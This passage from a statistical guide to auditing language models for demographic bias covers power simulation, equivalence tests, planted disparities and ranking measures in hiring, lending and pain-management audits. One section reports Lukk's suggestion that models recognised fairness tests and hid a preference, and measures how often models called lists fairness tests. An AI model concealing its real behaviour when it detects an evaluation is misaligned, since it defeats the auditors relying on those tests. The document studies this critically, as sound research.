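Their comparison of eleven models used even fewer vignettes, with each model answering ten for each combination. Significance then requires at least three flips, and if the true flip rate is 10 percent, three or more occur only 7 percent of the time. Pooling the models gives about 110 pairs and raises the power to about 67 percent. But the pooled test concerns only the models' average, and it assumes that their answers are independent even if several models saw the same vignette.

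Fifty vignettes are also too few to test whether flips favor one group. At a flip rate of 10 percent, only 38 percent of audits this size would produce at least six discordant pairs, the minimum McNemar's exact test needs to reach significance even if every flip goes against the same group.

### Simulating an audit before running it

The paired formula assumes one draw per condition, independent cases and no variation between names. For repeated draws, the variance formula given earlier can replace F, but a design with several names, wordings and draws soon becomes too complicated for a formula. The auditor can instead invent data with a known effect, analyse them as planned, and count how often the analysis finds the effect:

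1. Choose the true average effect, say two percentage points, and decide how much the effect varies between cases and how much acceptance rates vary between names.
2. Draw a probability p0 for each of N imaginary cases, so that the mix of clear and borderline cases resembles the pilot.
3. Give every name its own small shift, and assign the names to cases exactly as the real audit will.
4. Work out the probability of a yes for every case under each condition. Adding the effects on the scale of log odds keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, but the auditor then has to adjust the shift until the average effect is two points.
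5. Draw R yes-or-no answers for each case under each condition.
6. Run the planned analysis on these answers and record whether it gives p < 0.05.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least 1,000 times, with new cases and names each time. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions and a power near 80 percent, the simulation's own margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

Step 2 needs some care because a pilot case that got ten noes in ten draws probably has a low probability of a yes, but not necessarily zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated majority voting. The simulated floor after voting averaged 4.8 percent when they set unanimous cases to exactly 0 or 1, and 5.5 percent when they drew each probability from a distribution consistent with the ten answers. For a case with k yeses in R draws, this is a beta distribution with parameters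 k + 0.5 and R − k + 0.5, which most statistics packages can sample from.

The variance formula provides a rough check on the simulation. The figures below again assume a mean floor of 8.7 percent, a standard deviation of ten percentage points for the case-level effects, and a standard deviation of two points between names. The true effect is two points.

| Cases | Draws per condition | Names per group | Approximate power |
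|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50 | 92% |

The last two designs each require 10,000 calls. If the simulation and the formula give very different results, one of them probably contains a mistake.

The auditor should then set the average effect to zero, keep all the other variation, and run the simulation again. About 5 percent of the results should be significant. A much higher share means the analysis ignores a source of uncertainty. For example, with 1,000 cases and only two names per group, an analysis that allows for variation between cases but not between names would give a false positive in almost 40 percent of audits.

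Publishing the code for a power calculation lets others check it. Żatuchin withdrew two power values reported in the first version of *The Dice Roll Method* because no code in the project's repositories computed them, and replaced them with results from a new simulation.

When an audit varies several attributes at once, the number of versions of each case grows quickly, because K attributes with two values each give 2^K combinations. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) extends sample-size and power calculations to audits of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes.

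### What NIST AI 800-3 recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. It compares ways of estimating the two in simulated data and in the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks.

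Auditors face the same choice, as in the earlier example of a hospital with ten standard cases. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, uses benchmark scores to illustrate how this choice can change the result, since two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

NIST recommends that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating, use an explicit statistical model, and disclose its assumptions. It presents mixed-effects models as promising because they can give narrower intervals than simple averages when their assumptions hold. Żatuchin writes that the NIST report recommends combining these models with simulation-based power analysis. Neither NIST's announcement nor the report's abstract mentions power analysis, so Żatuchin's account alone is not enough to attribute that advice to NIST.

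The mixed models are still useful for planning because they separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In a NIST example, a set of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question. Logical arguments showed the opposite pattern. An auditor can use a pilot with repeated draws to split the variation in a name's effect in the same way, then put the two parts into the earlier formula for the best number of draws per case.

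## What a null result can show

An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. When Young and Matthews gave Gemma 3 12B a set of emergency cases, the model recommended a strong opioid for Black women ten percentage points less often than for White men with the same symptoms. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.37), but the 95 percent interval ran from 23 points less often to 3 points more often. The data are therefore compatible with no bias, and also with a bias large enough that 23 fewer in every 100 Black women would be recommended the drug.

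Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. He searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, nearly all of which relied on a non-significant test. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) is more careful in reporting a test of whether a patient's apparent identity changes the pain scores that models invent when pressed to rate an uninformative transcript. The test detected no bias, but it had only 51 participants, and the paper calls the result an absence of evidence.

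### Interpreting a minimum detectable effect

The simplest way to make a null result informative is to publish the minimum detectable effect with it. Suppose an audit of 500 résumés produces 37 discordant pairs, 18 in one direction and 19 in the other. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 3.4 points. An audit of this size would miss a true effect of 3.4 points one time in five. It would miss an effect of 2.1 points, the racial gap among large US employers, about six times in ten.

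The minimum detectable effect depends on the audit's size and noise, not on the direction of the flips. If the 37 flipped pairs had split 24 to 13, the result would still be non-significant (p = 0.07) and the minimum detectable effect would still be 3.4 points, but the estimate would be −2.2 points, with a 95 percent interval reaching −4.6. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, warn that a non-significant result does not establish that an effect is absent, even when power is high. Once the data are in, the interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable effect to which effects remain possible.

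### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual question. The auditor first fixes an equivalence margin, M, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the effect is −M or lower, and that it is +M or higher. The standard procedure, called *two one-sided tests*, uses two statistics:

z1 = (estimate + M) / standard error

z2 = (M − estimate) / standard error

The auditor can claim equivalence if both test statistics exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −M and +M. The interval is 90 percent because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail. A true effect cannot lie beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5 percent.

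In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the Black name raised GPT-5.4-mini's yes rate by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.175. For a margin of one point, about half the gap among large US employers, the test statistics are z1 = 1.14/0.175 = 6.5 and z2 = 0.86/0.175 = 4.9, and the 90 percent interval runs from −0.15 to +0.43. Both tests pass, so the audit can rule out an average effect of one point or more in either direction for applicants and postings like these.

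An estimate can differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent to zero within the margin. Lakens lists four possible combinations, and all four appear here with a margin of one point:

| Audit | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 24,024 pairs | +0.14 | −0.21 to +0.48 | −0.15 to +0.43 | No | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B, 24,024 pairs | +0.67 | +0.48 to +0.86 | +0.51 to +0.83 | Yes | Yes |
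| GPT-3.5-turbo, 24,024 pairs | −2.12 | −2.43 to −1.82 | −2.38 to −1.87 | Yes | No |
| Invented audit, 500 pairs, split 18 to 19 | +0.20 | −2.2 to +2.6 | −1.8 to +2.2 | No | No |

GPT-5.4-mini and the invented audit both have "no significant difference", but only GPT-5.4-mini's result is evidence of roughly equal treatment.

Equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting an effect of the same size. Adapting Lakens's formula to paired yes-or-no decisions gives, for 80 percent power:

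N = 8.56 × F / M²

With a discordance rate F of 8.7 percent and a margin of two points, the formula gives about 1,860 pairs, compared with 1,700 to detect a two-point effect. The formula assumes that the true effect is exactly zero. If the name has a harmless one-point effect, showing that the effect is within two points takes about 5,400 pairs.

In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) also recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors for researchers who want evidence that there is no effect at all. An auditor usually needs to know whether an effect is small enough to tolerate, and an interval shows this more directly.

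### When no pair is discordant

Suppose an audit of 100 independent cases produces no discordant pairs. If the true flip rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^100. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit of f = 2.95 percent, so a flip rate of about 3 percent is still plausible. The same calculation gives a limit of 5.8 percent for 50 cases and 39 percent for six. For larger audits, the limit is roughly 3/N, where N is the number of cases.

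When no pairs are discordant, the usual formulas fail because the standard error is zero. Young and Matthews found that, on six cases, GPT-4.1 mini made the same strong-opioid decisions for every other identity as for the White man. Their analysis therefore gave an interval of zero width, a minimum detectable effect of zero and equivalence within ten points for all seven identities. But six unchanged cases cannot rule out that a new name or label would change the decision in more than a third of similar cases.

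### Planting a disparity

A null result can also come from a mistake. If a bug swaps the name labels at random before the analysis, real differences will cancel out. An auditor can check for this with a *planted disparity*, a difference of known size that the audit should recover.

An auditor can most easily plant a known effect in the stored answers. In GPT-5.4-mini's data, the auditor could randomly pick 480 applicants who got a yes under the Black name and change those answers to no. These applicants make up 2 percent of the pairs, so the estimate should fall from +0.14 to −1.86 points. Repeating this with different random applicants also checks how precisely the analysis recovers the change.

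Planting a gap by changing stored answers cannot reveal a mistake in the prompts. If the code sent the same name twice, the audit would find almost perfect equality, pass the equivalence test and still recover the planted gap. To check the whole process, the auditor can plant the gap in the résumés before sending them, for example by replacing 5 percent of the comparison résumés with ones that the model always rejects. At a yes rate of 78 percent, the planted gap should be about 3.9 percentage points.

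The planted difference should be about as large as the effect the audit needs to exclude. Recovering a much larger one shows only that the process is not badly broken. Vohra and Ravikiran, for instance, reliably recovered large planted disparities but not ones as small as the effects in dispute.

Even successful recovery does not show that the model made a judgement that a bias could influence. In a pilot, Young and Matthews used patient descriptions that included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10". Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B copied the patient's number every time, and the other two models did so in 61 and 83 percent of answers. The models treated all the identities almost identically because they were mostly copying the ratings instead of assessing pain. Young and Matthews then replaced the ratings with observed behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room.

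### A null result in pain management

The main audit, published in November 2026, had two studies. The first used four open-weight models and six acute-pain vignettes, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each patient appeared under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. The prompt either stated the identity or gave only a name, with two names per group. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. Young and Matthews compared the results for each identity with those for a White man on the same case and random seed. They expected no differences when the prompt stated race and sex, but they expected lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with non-White names.

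No difference survived correction for multiple comparisons under either kind of cue. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.12 points. For strong opioids, the minimum detectable effects ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, but that calculation assumes the 30 or 60 pairs per identity are independent, and the pairs come from only six cases. With the case as the unit of analysis, the intervals extended as far as −25 and +20 points, so the first study could not exclude opioid differences of about 20 points.

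The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 24 configurations answered the six vignettes, and 17 of them also answered 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant when the correction was applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men ten percentage points more often than to White men.

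The figure of 1,386 comparisons makes the null result look stronger than it is. In 672 of them, the data came from only the six vignettes, and the smallest possible p-value with six cases is 0.031. That is not significant after correcting for seven identities, let alone after a realistic correction for hundreds of comparisons, so nearly half the comparisons were almost certain to come out null however the models behaved.

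The equivalence tests on the 50 clinician-written cases provide better evidence. There were 238 comparisons for each outcome:

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Smallest margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 238 within 1 point | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 | 16.3 percentage points |
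| High dose recommended | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 | 15.7 percentage points |

The result for pain ratings is strong. The opioid results are weaker, and Young and Matthews describe them as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof that none exists.

Young and Matthews also compared these changes with the noise floors. Across all the outcomes on the 50 cases, changing both the patient's identity and the seed altered answers more often than changing the seed alone, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. This small excess doesn't rule out larger effects on individual patients. In a yes-or-no decision, if changing the identity shifted every patient's probability of a yes by seven percentage points, in either direction, the excess would still be about 0.5 points, since 0.07² is about 0.005.

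Neither study was preregistered. Young and Matthews finalized the hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, and added that study's equivalence tests after a review of the first draft. They had also seen interim results from the second study while testing the analysis code. They therefore call all the analyses exploratory.

### Choosing the margin

The one-point margin for pain is half of a two-point change that earlier research found clinically important. That research followed changes within patients with chronic pain, and Young and Matthews concede that the margin is generous for a comparison between groups. Nearly half of the Black patients could get ratings two points too low, and the average gap would still fall within the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives another basis for a margin, the 9-millimetre change on a 100-millimetre back pain scale at which patients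 begin to say they feel slightly better. This also measures what one patient notices, so it is little help in deciding how large an average gap between races is acceptable.

Young and Matthews give no clinical reason for the ten-point opioid margin, but they cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid. A ten-point margin would barely exclude a model that reproduced this 11-point gap. By contrast, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) sets a margin of two percentage points for differences in a detector's accuracy between speaker groups, and requires the whole 99 percent interval to lie inside it.

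Lakens suggests that psychologists without a practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. He adds that this does not show that smaller effects are meaningless to everyone. The rule is a poor one for audits because a company could widen its margin by testing fewer cases. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their margins in advance at the sizes of published effects. This is a good way to test whether an earlier finding recurs, but smaller effects could still be harmful.

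The margin sets how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and it cannot be chosen on statistical grounds alone. A vendor benefits from a wide margin and a critic from a narrow one, so neither should choose it alone. A regulator, or a panel that includes people subject to the decisions, would be better placed to choose. If the benchmark is the disparity in human decisions, the margin should be well below it. Otherwise, a model could pass while preserving most of that disparity.

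### Margins chosen after the data

Many equivalence claims are open to the obvious objection that the researcher chose the margin after seeing the interval. In the extreme case Campbell and Gustafson describe, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, and the researcher sets the margin at 0.51 and claims equivalence. Someone who always does this will always be able to claim equivalence, so the test no longer limits false claims.

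They trace the problem to dependence between the margin and the data, rather than to timing alone. Two drug reviews illustrate this. Trials of ximelagatran, a blood thinner, met a margin that the researchers had set beforehand, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration later judged that margin too generous. The agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, the company had set no margin, but an agency reviewer accepted that the drug was no worse than the comparison because the result fell within the standard margin for insulins.

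Tightening a margin after seeing the results is safer than widening it, but the tighter claim may not replicate. Campbell and Gustafson discuss a procedure in which the analyst tests many margins and claims the narrowest one that passes. This does not raise the false positive rate, but an identical second study would confirm the claim only about half the time. The smallest margins in the table above are therefore useful for describing the data, but a new audit would not reliably meet them.

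For pain ratings, the late choice of margin matters little. The one-point margin came from earlier patient research, and every result on the 50 cases would also pass with a margin about a quarter as large. The opioid conclusion depends much more on the choice of margin, since only half of the high-dose comparisons pass with a five-point margin. Publishing the intervals lets readers apply their own margins.

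### Where a null stops applying

Lakens notes that a finding of equivalence applies only to the manipulation and measure tested. Young and Matthews's results show how much can depend on the cue. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's ten-point difference for Black men appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. When the prompt used names instead, no identity's result differed from the White man's by more than five points.

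The choice of name may matter too. In the first study, Gemma 3 12B rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh. Auditors who used only the name Greg Baker might have reported a pattern, but with only Todd Walsh they would have found almost nothing. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the names, so it could be chance.

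The clinician-written cases also provide little evidence about whether a model would withhold opioids unequally from patients for whom the decision is less clear. The expert's reference answer in all 50 is to offer an opioid at the low dose, and 9 of the 17 configurations offered one to the White man at least 95 percent of the time. A null result in pain management also does not rule out unequal treatment in other medical tasks. In the same researchers' triage audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly leaned towards rating women as less urgent.

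Changing the software can alter decisions even when the model's name stays the same. A 16-bit copy of Gemma 3 12B, served by a commercial provider, recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The copies also differed in serving software and prompt format, so compression may not be the cause. Young and Matthews found no change in the differences between identities, but conclude that an audit of one configuration does not certify another.

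The gap is wider when a provider retires a model. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement its provider recommends, on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The usual decision reversed in 19 cases, 18 of them from approve to decline. Some settings differed between the two models, and the comparison did not test for demographic bias. But so many decisions changed that a company switching models this way needs a new audit.

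## Rankings and side-by-side comparisons

Recruiters often want a model to rank applications rather than decide on each one alone. An auditor can test this by putting several applications in one prompt and asking the model to rank them. Each applicant's result then depends on who else is on the list.

Suppose a model ranks four applicants and puts Emily Walsh's résumé third. When the auditor changes the name to Lakisha Washington, the résumé drops to fourth. The applicant who was fourth moves up, although nothing in that applicant's file has changed. The four ranks add up to ten in any order, so the average change over the whole list is zero however strongly the model reacts to the name. The auditor therefore has to measure the change in rank for the applicant whose name changed, and should treat the ranks from one prompt as one cluster.

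Even a candidate with no chance of winning can affect how a model judges the others. A *decoy* is a candidate who is clearly worse than one rival but not worse than another, which can make the first rival look better. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests decoys on jobs with two equally important requirements, such as a developer's years of front-end and back-end experience, and reports that the decoys biased the models' choices. The result of an audit that always uses the same rivals may therefore hold only for those rivals.

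### Four measures of a ranking

In a hypothetical audit, a model ranks four equally strong applicants, two with white-sounding names (Emily Walsh and Greg Baker) and two with Black-sounding names (Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones). It puts Walsh first, Washington second, Baker third and Jones fourth.

| Measure | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 |
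| Share of the four Black–white pairs won | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Share reaching the top 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Share reaching the top 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Share reaching the top 3 | 100% | 50% |

The mean rank difference is one position against the Black names, and the estimated probability that the model places a Black name above a white one is 25 percent. But if the employer interviews the top two, both groups are interviewed at the same rate. The share reaching the top k is the closest of these measures to a real decision, if k is the number of people the employer interviews. The mean rank uses the whole list, but a one-position difference is much larger among four applicants than among fifty.

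The fourth measure, the *rank-ordered logit*, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The model picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. Each applicant has a weight, and the probability of being picked next is that weight divided by the total weight of everyone still on the list. If each Black name has weight 1 and each white name has weight θ, the order in the example has probability:

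θ/(2θ + 2) × 1/(θ + 2) × θ/(θ + 1)

When θ = 1, all 24 possible orders are equally likely, so this probability is 1/24. The probability is highest at θ = 2.56, so that is the estimate. Software usually reports its logarithm, 0.94. At this estimate, the chance that a white name beats a Black one is θ/(θ + 1), or 72 percent.

One ranking is far too little data to estimate θ, so in a real audit the analyst fits it to hundreds of rankings at once and adds terms for each applicant's qualifications and place on the list. The method assumes that the odds of one applicant ranking above another do not depend on who else is present, and decoys can violate this assumption. It is best used as a check on the simpler measures.

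### The effect of list position

The order of the résumés in the prompt can change the result. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 15 candidates, only one of whom matched the job. An untuned small model did well when the matching résumé came first, but showed severe position bias overall.

Models don't always favor the items listed first. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) shuffled lists of films and books before asking models to rank them for a user. If position had no effect, an item from any position would reach the top k of K with probability k/K, which is 20 percent for the top 5 of 25. Llama 3.2 3B put films from early positions in the top five less often than films from later ones. An auditor therefore can't correct for position by assuming a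 standard advantage for the first applicant.

With two candidates, the usual remedy is to run both orders and average. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, did this with twelve models, mostly built to return typed decisions instead of text. Swapping two answer options changed between 0.0 and 72.6 percent of choices, depending on the model. In another test, the models saw two sentences and judged whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. For each pair, the researchers report two numbers:

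two-order mean = (probability of picking the stereotypical sentence when it is first + the same when it is second) / 2

order swing = the first probability − the second

In one extreme result, the two probabilities were 1.00 and 0.005. The model was responding almost entirely to position, but averaging the two gives about 0.50, which looks like perfect balance.

A strong position effect can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model slightly prefers Lakisha Washington's application, by 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With no position effect, it picks her 55 percent of the time. If being first adds 3 on the same scale and being second subtracts 3, it picks her 96.1 percent of the time when she is first and 5.7 percent when she is second. The average is 50.9 percent, less than one point above even, compared with five points without the position effect. Averaging over both orders is still right,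 but the auditor should report the difference between the orders alongside the average.

Averaging over orders does not remove sampling noise. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) made models choose which of two groups to save from death. They asked each question eight times, four in each order. When they reran the unchanged questions from this and two other benchmarks, choice rates still moved by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average.

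### Balancing group, quality and position

Four applicants can appear in 24 orders, but an auditor doesn't need all of them. A *Latin square* is a set of four orders in which every group occupies every position once. If the applications also differ in quality, a *Graeco-Latin square* balances that too. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models judge requests for financial aid and used this arrangement for four races and four requests:

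| Prompt | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, request 1 | Black, request 2 | Hispanic, request 3 | Asian, request 4 |
| 2 | Black, request 3 | White, request 4 | Asian, request 1 | Hispanic, request 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, request 4 | Asian, request 3 | White, request 2 | Black, request 1 |
| 4 | Asian, request 2 | Hispanic, request 1 | Black, request 4 | White, request 3 |

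Every race appears once in each position and once with each request, and every request appears once in each position. If a request's rank depends only on its strength and its place on the list, and the two effects are additive, all four races get the same average rank. No prompt contains four identical requests, so the test is also harder to recognise.

The square uses only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of race, request and position. The white name, for example, is paired with request 1 only in first place. If coming first helps request 1 more than the other requests, white names get the benefit, and the auditor may mistake it for a racial preference. Lukk reduces this risk by shuffling which races and requests fill which places in the square for each category of need.

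*Placebo groups* test whether the whole design works. The auditor fills the same square with names that all suggest one race and sex, divides them into four arbitrary groups and runs the usual analysis. A gap between these groups can come only from chance, differences between individual names or a mistake in the design.

### Kendall's tau and other measures without direction

Researchers often compare two rankings of the same candidates with *Kendall's tau*. They take every possible pair of candidates and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

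τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Four candidates form six pairs, so if a name change makes two neighbours trade places, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, whether Lakisha Washington moved up or down. Like a flip rate, τ measures how much the ranking changed but not whom the change helped, so it needs the same kind of baseline.

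Bito and colleagues used three small models to rank each list of 25 items in 20 shuffled orders. They read the rankings from the models' probabilities, so random sampling did not affect the results. The average tau between rankings of the same list ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2, so shuffling the list reversed 15 to 21 percent of pairs. An auditor who changed the names and the list order together might get a tau of 0.65 even if the names had no effect.

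They also found that treating positions equally on average does not make rankings stable. One correction method, STELLA, made the chances of reaching the top five more even across input positions in the setting they plotted. But its tau was below 0.13 for every model and dataset, much worse than with no correction.

The average size of a rank change, ignoring its direction, has the same weakness as tau. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used it with eight other measures to audit a résumé-ranking system with 100 invented candidates and five jobs. Shifts in scores and in who stayed in the top k were within tolerance for every demographic change. The average absolute rank change and a measure of ranking quality gave borderline warnings, one of them for the neutral baseline, which had no demographic change. They argue from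 this for using many measures. But the baseline warning is more likely to reflect general instability than bias, and the signed change in rank would be a better guide.

### Permitting ties or forcing an order

If four files are identical except for the names, the sensible answer is a four-way tie, but many audits don't allow ties. Lukk asked for a strict order and counted ties as invalid answers. Models still gave ties in 6.8 percent of prompts where only race differed, compared with 0.06 percent where the requests also differed. Counting those ties as zero difference changed the racial gaps by no more than 0.002 positions, so the rule did little harm here.

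In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés that differed only in a final section about community work and interests. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. The models selected the other résumés at 0.39 times the rate of those with Anglo-Australian cues, far below the four-fifths threshold. If both rates come from the same two-way choices, the models chose the Anglo-Australian version about 72 percent of the time.

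Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious because it disappears once the models may declare a tie. The disappearance does not quite establish this, since a weak but real preference would disappear too. Their main comparison ran every pair in both orders, so position alone could not have favoured one group. But the résumés contained different sentences, so a forced choice could reflect the quality of the text. The models preferred a section with no ethnic cues to every version with them, including the Anglo one. When the same models scored each résumé separately, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100.

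The best argument for making the model rank candidates without ties is that employers have to choose. If five people tie for two interviews, something has to break the tie, and a slight preference in the model could decide every close case. Forced choices can detect such a preference, while a list of ties gives no estimate of it. But Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a model forced to rank identical files must answer arbitrarily, with position as the only systematic influence. Rotating the positions partly addresses that objection, but the result still measures the model's guesses rather than its judgments.

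For most audits, it is better to allow ties and use files of different quality, because the model can then rank them on real differences. If the deployed system forces an order, the audit should too, and it should run every rotation and include placebo groups.

### The reversal between rating and ranking

Lukk's main finding was that the direction of bias depended on whether the models rated requests or ranked them. When the 14 models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly smaller advantages. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, with an interval that just included zero, and Black claimants showed no gap.

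In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each domain the models rated 12 invented files under 40 names, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in groups of four with ties permitted. There were four kinds of list:

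| Applications on the list | What the names or details vary | Lists tied | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality | Race | 0% | 2% |
| Different quality | Nothing relevant (placebo groups) | 0% | 5% |

In a separate task, Lukk's models divided $10,000 equally between claimants in nearly every prompt where only race differed, and Lukk suggested that they had recognised the test and were hiding a preference. But Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied every list in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed (second row), so the ties may simply be the correct response to identical files. Because recognition and identical content always occurred together, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

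Multiple-choice questions can overstate how often models recognize a fairness test, because offering that answer can prompt models to choose it. This evidently happened when Vohra and Ravikiran gave models a multiple-choice list of possible purposes. The models called 70 percent of the disguised racial lists fairness tests, but also 74 percent of the placebo lists, which contained no racial contrast.

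Lukk also reported that the average racial gap in dollars rose from $36 in obvious tests to $121 in disguised ones. Each figure averages one absolute gap per model, so noise raises it, and noise can raise it more with lists of different requests than with lists that nearly all end in an equal split. Placebo groups would have shown how much of the $121 was noise.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal. They planned 36 contrasts, covering four groups in three domains and three formats, and none remained significant after correction. Their primary test was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which includes a reversal of the size Lukk found.

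The rating results do not rule out a small advantage for Black names. The estimated advantage in lending was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, and would have been significant if it had been the only test. The estimate for hiring was almost the same size.

For rankings, the first hiring sample was too small to be informative, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 lists for a total of 750. The difference between Black and white names was then 0.008 positions in favor of Black names, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.036 positions against them to 0.052 in their favor. The whole interval is within the margin of 0.067 positions that Vohra and Ravikiran had fixed in advance.

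However, the 0.067 came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, and the equivalence test covers only Black names, for which Lukk found no ranking penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran also disclose that they decided to add the lists after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remains possible in both.

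The planted disparities mentioned earlier were in the triage rankings. A planted disparity of 0.50 was estimated at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the second estimate, −0.07 to 0.22, included zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's own aid requests through the five models. The estimates were in the same direction as Lukk's, with Asian claimants 0.064 positions behind and Black claimants rated 0.193 points higher, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the aid requests. It may also depend on forcing a strict order, which Lukk did but they did not.

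An applicant's position in the list affected the rankings about as much as any demographic detail. In the disguised lists, the first applicant gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects is uncertain, so the data do not establish that position matters more.

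In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, one result seemed to show serious bias, with Black names scoring 0.32 standard deviations lower than white names under a reworded rating instruction. But the schedule that assigned names to files used a repeating cycle whose length shared a common factor with the number of files, so each file kept getting the same small subset of names. Under the original instruction, the files that received Black names had averaged 2.96, while those that received white names had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same files across wordings, the effect fell to −0.01. An auditor who takes a subset of a balanced design should check that the subset is still balanced.

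### Do the two hiring audits conflict?

Taken at face value, the two audits disagree about yes-or-no hiring decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate a gap of −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Gao and colleagues found nine significant gaps in favour of Black names, and even the smallest, at 0.37 points, falls outside that interval.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
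|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 | 5 |
| Applicant profiles | 24,024, for 6,006 job postings | 12 |
| Decisions per race and model | 24,024 | 120 |
| Names | Distinctive names from earlier hiring experiments | 40 names matched on perceived competence |
| Effect of a Black name | −2.12 to +3.01 points, by model | −0.2 points, all models together |

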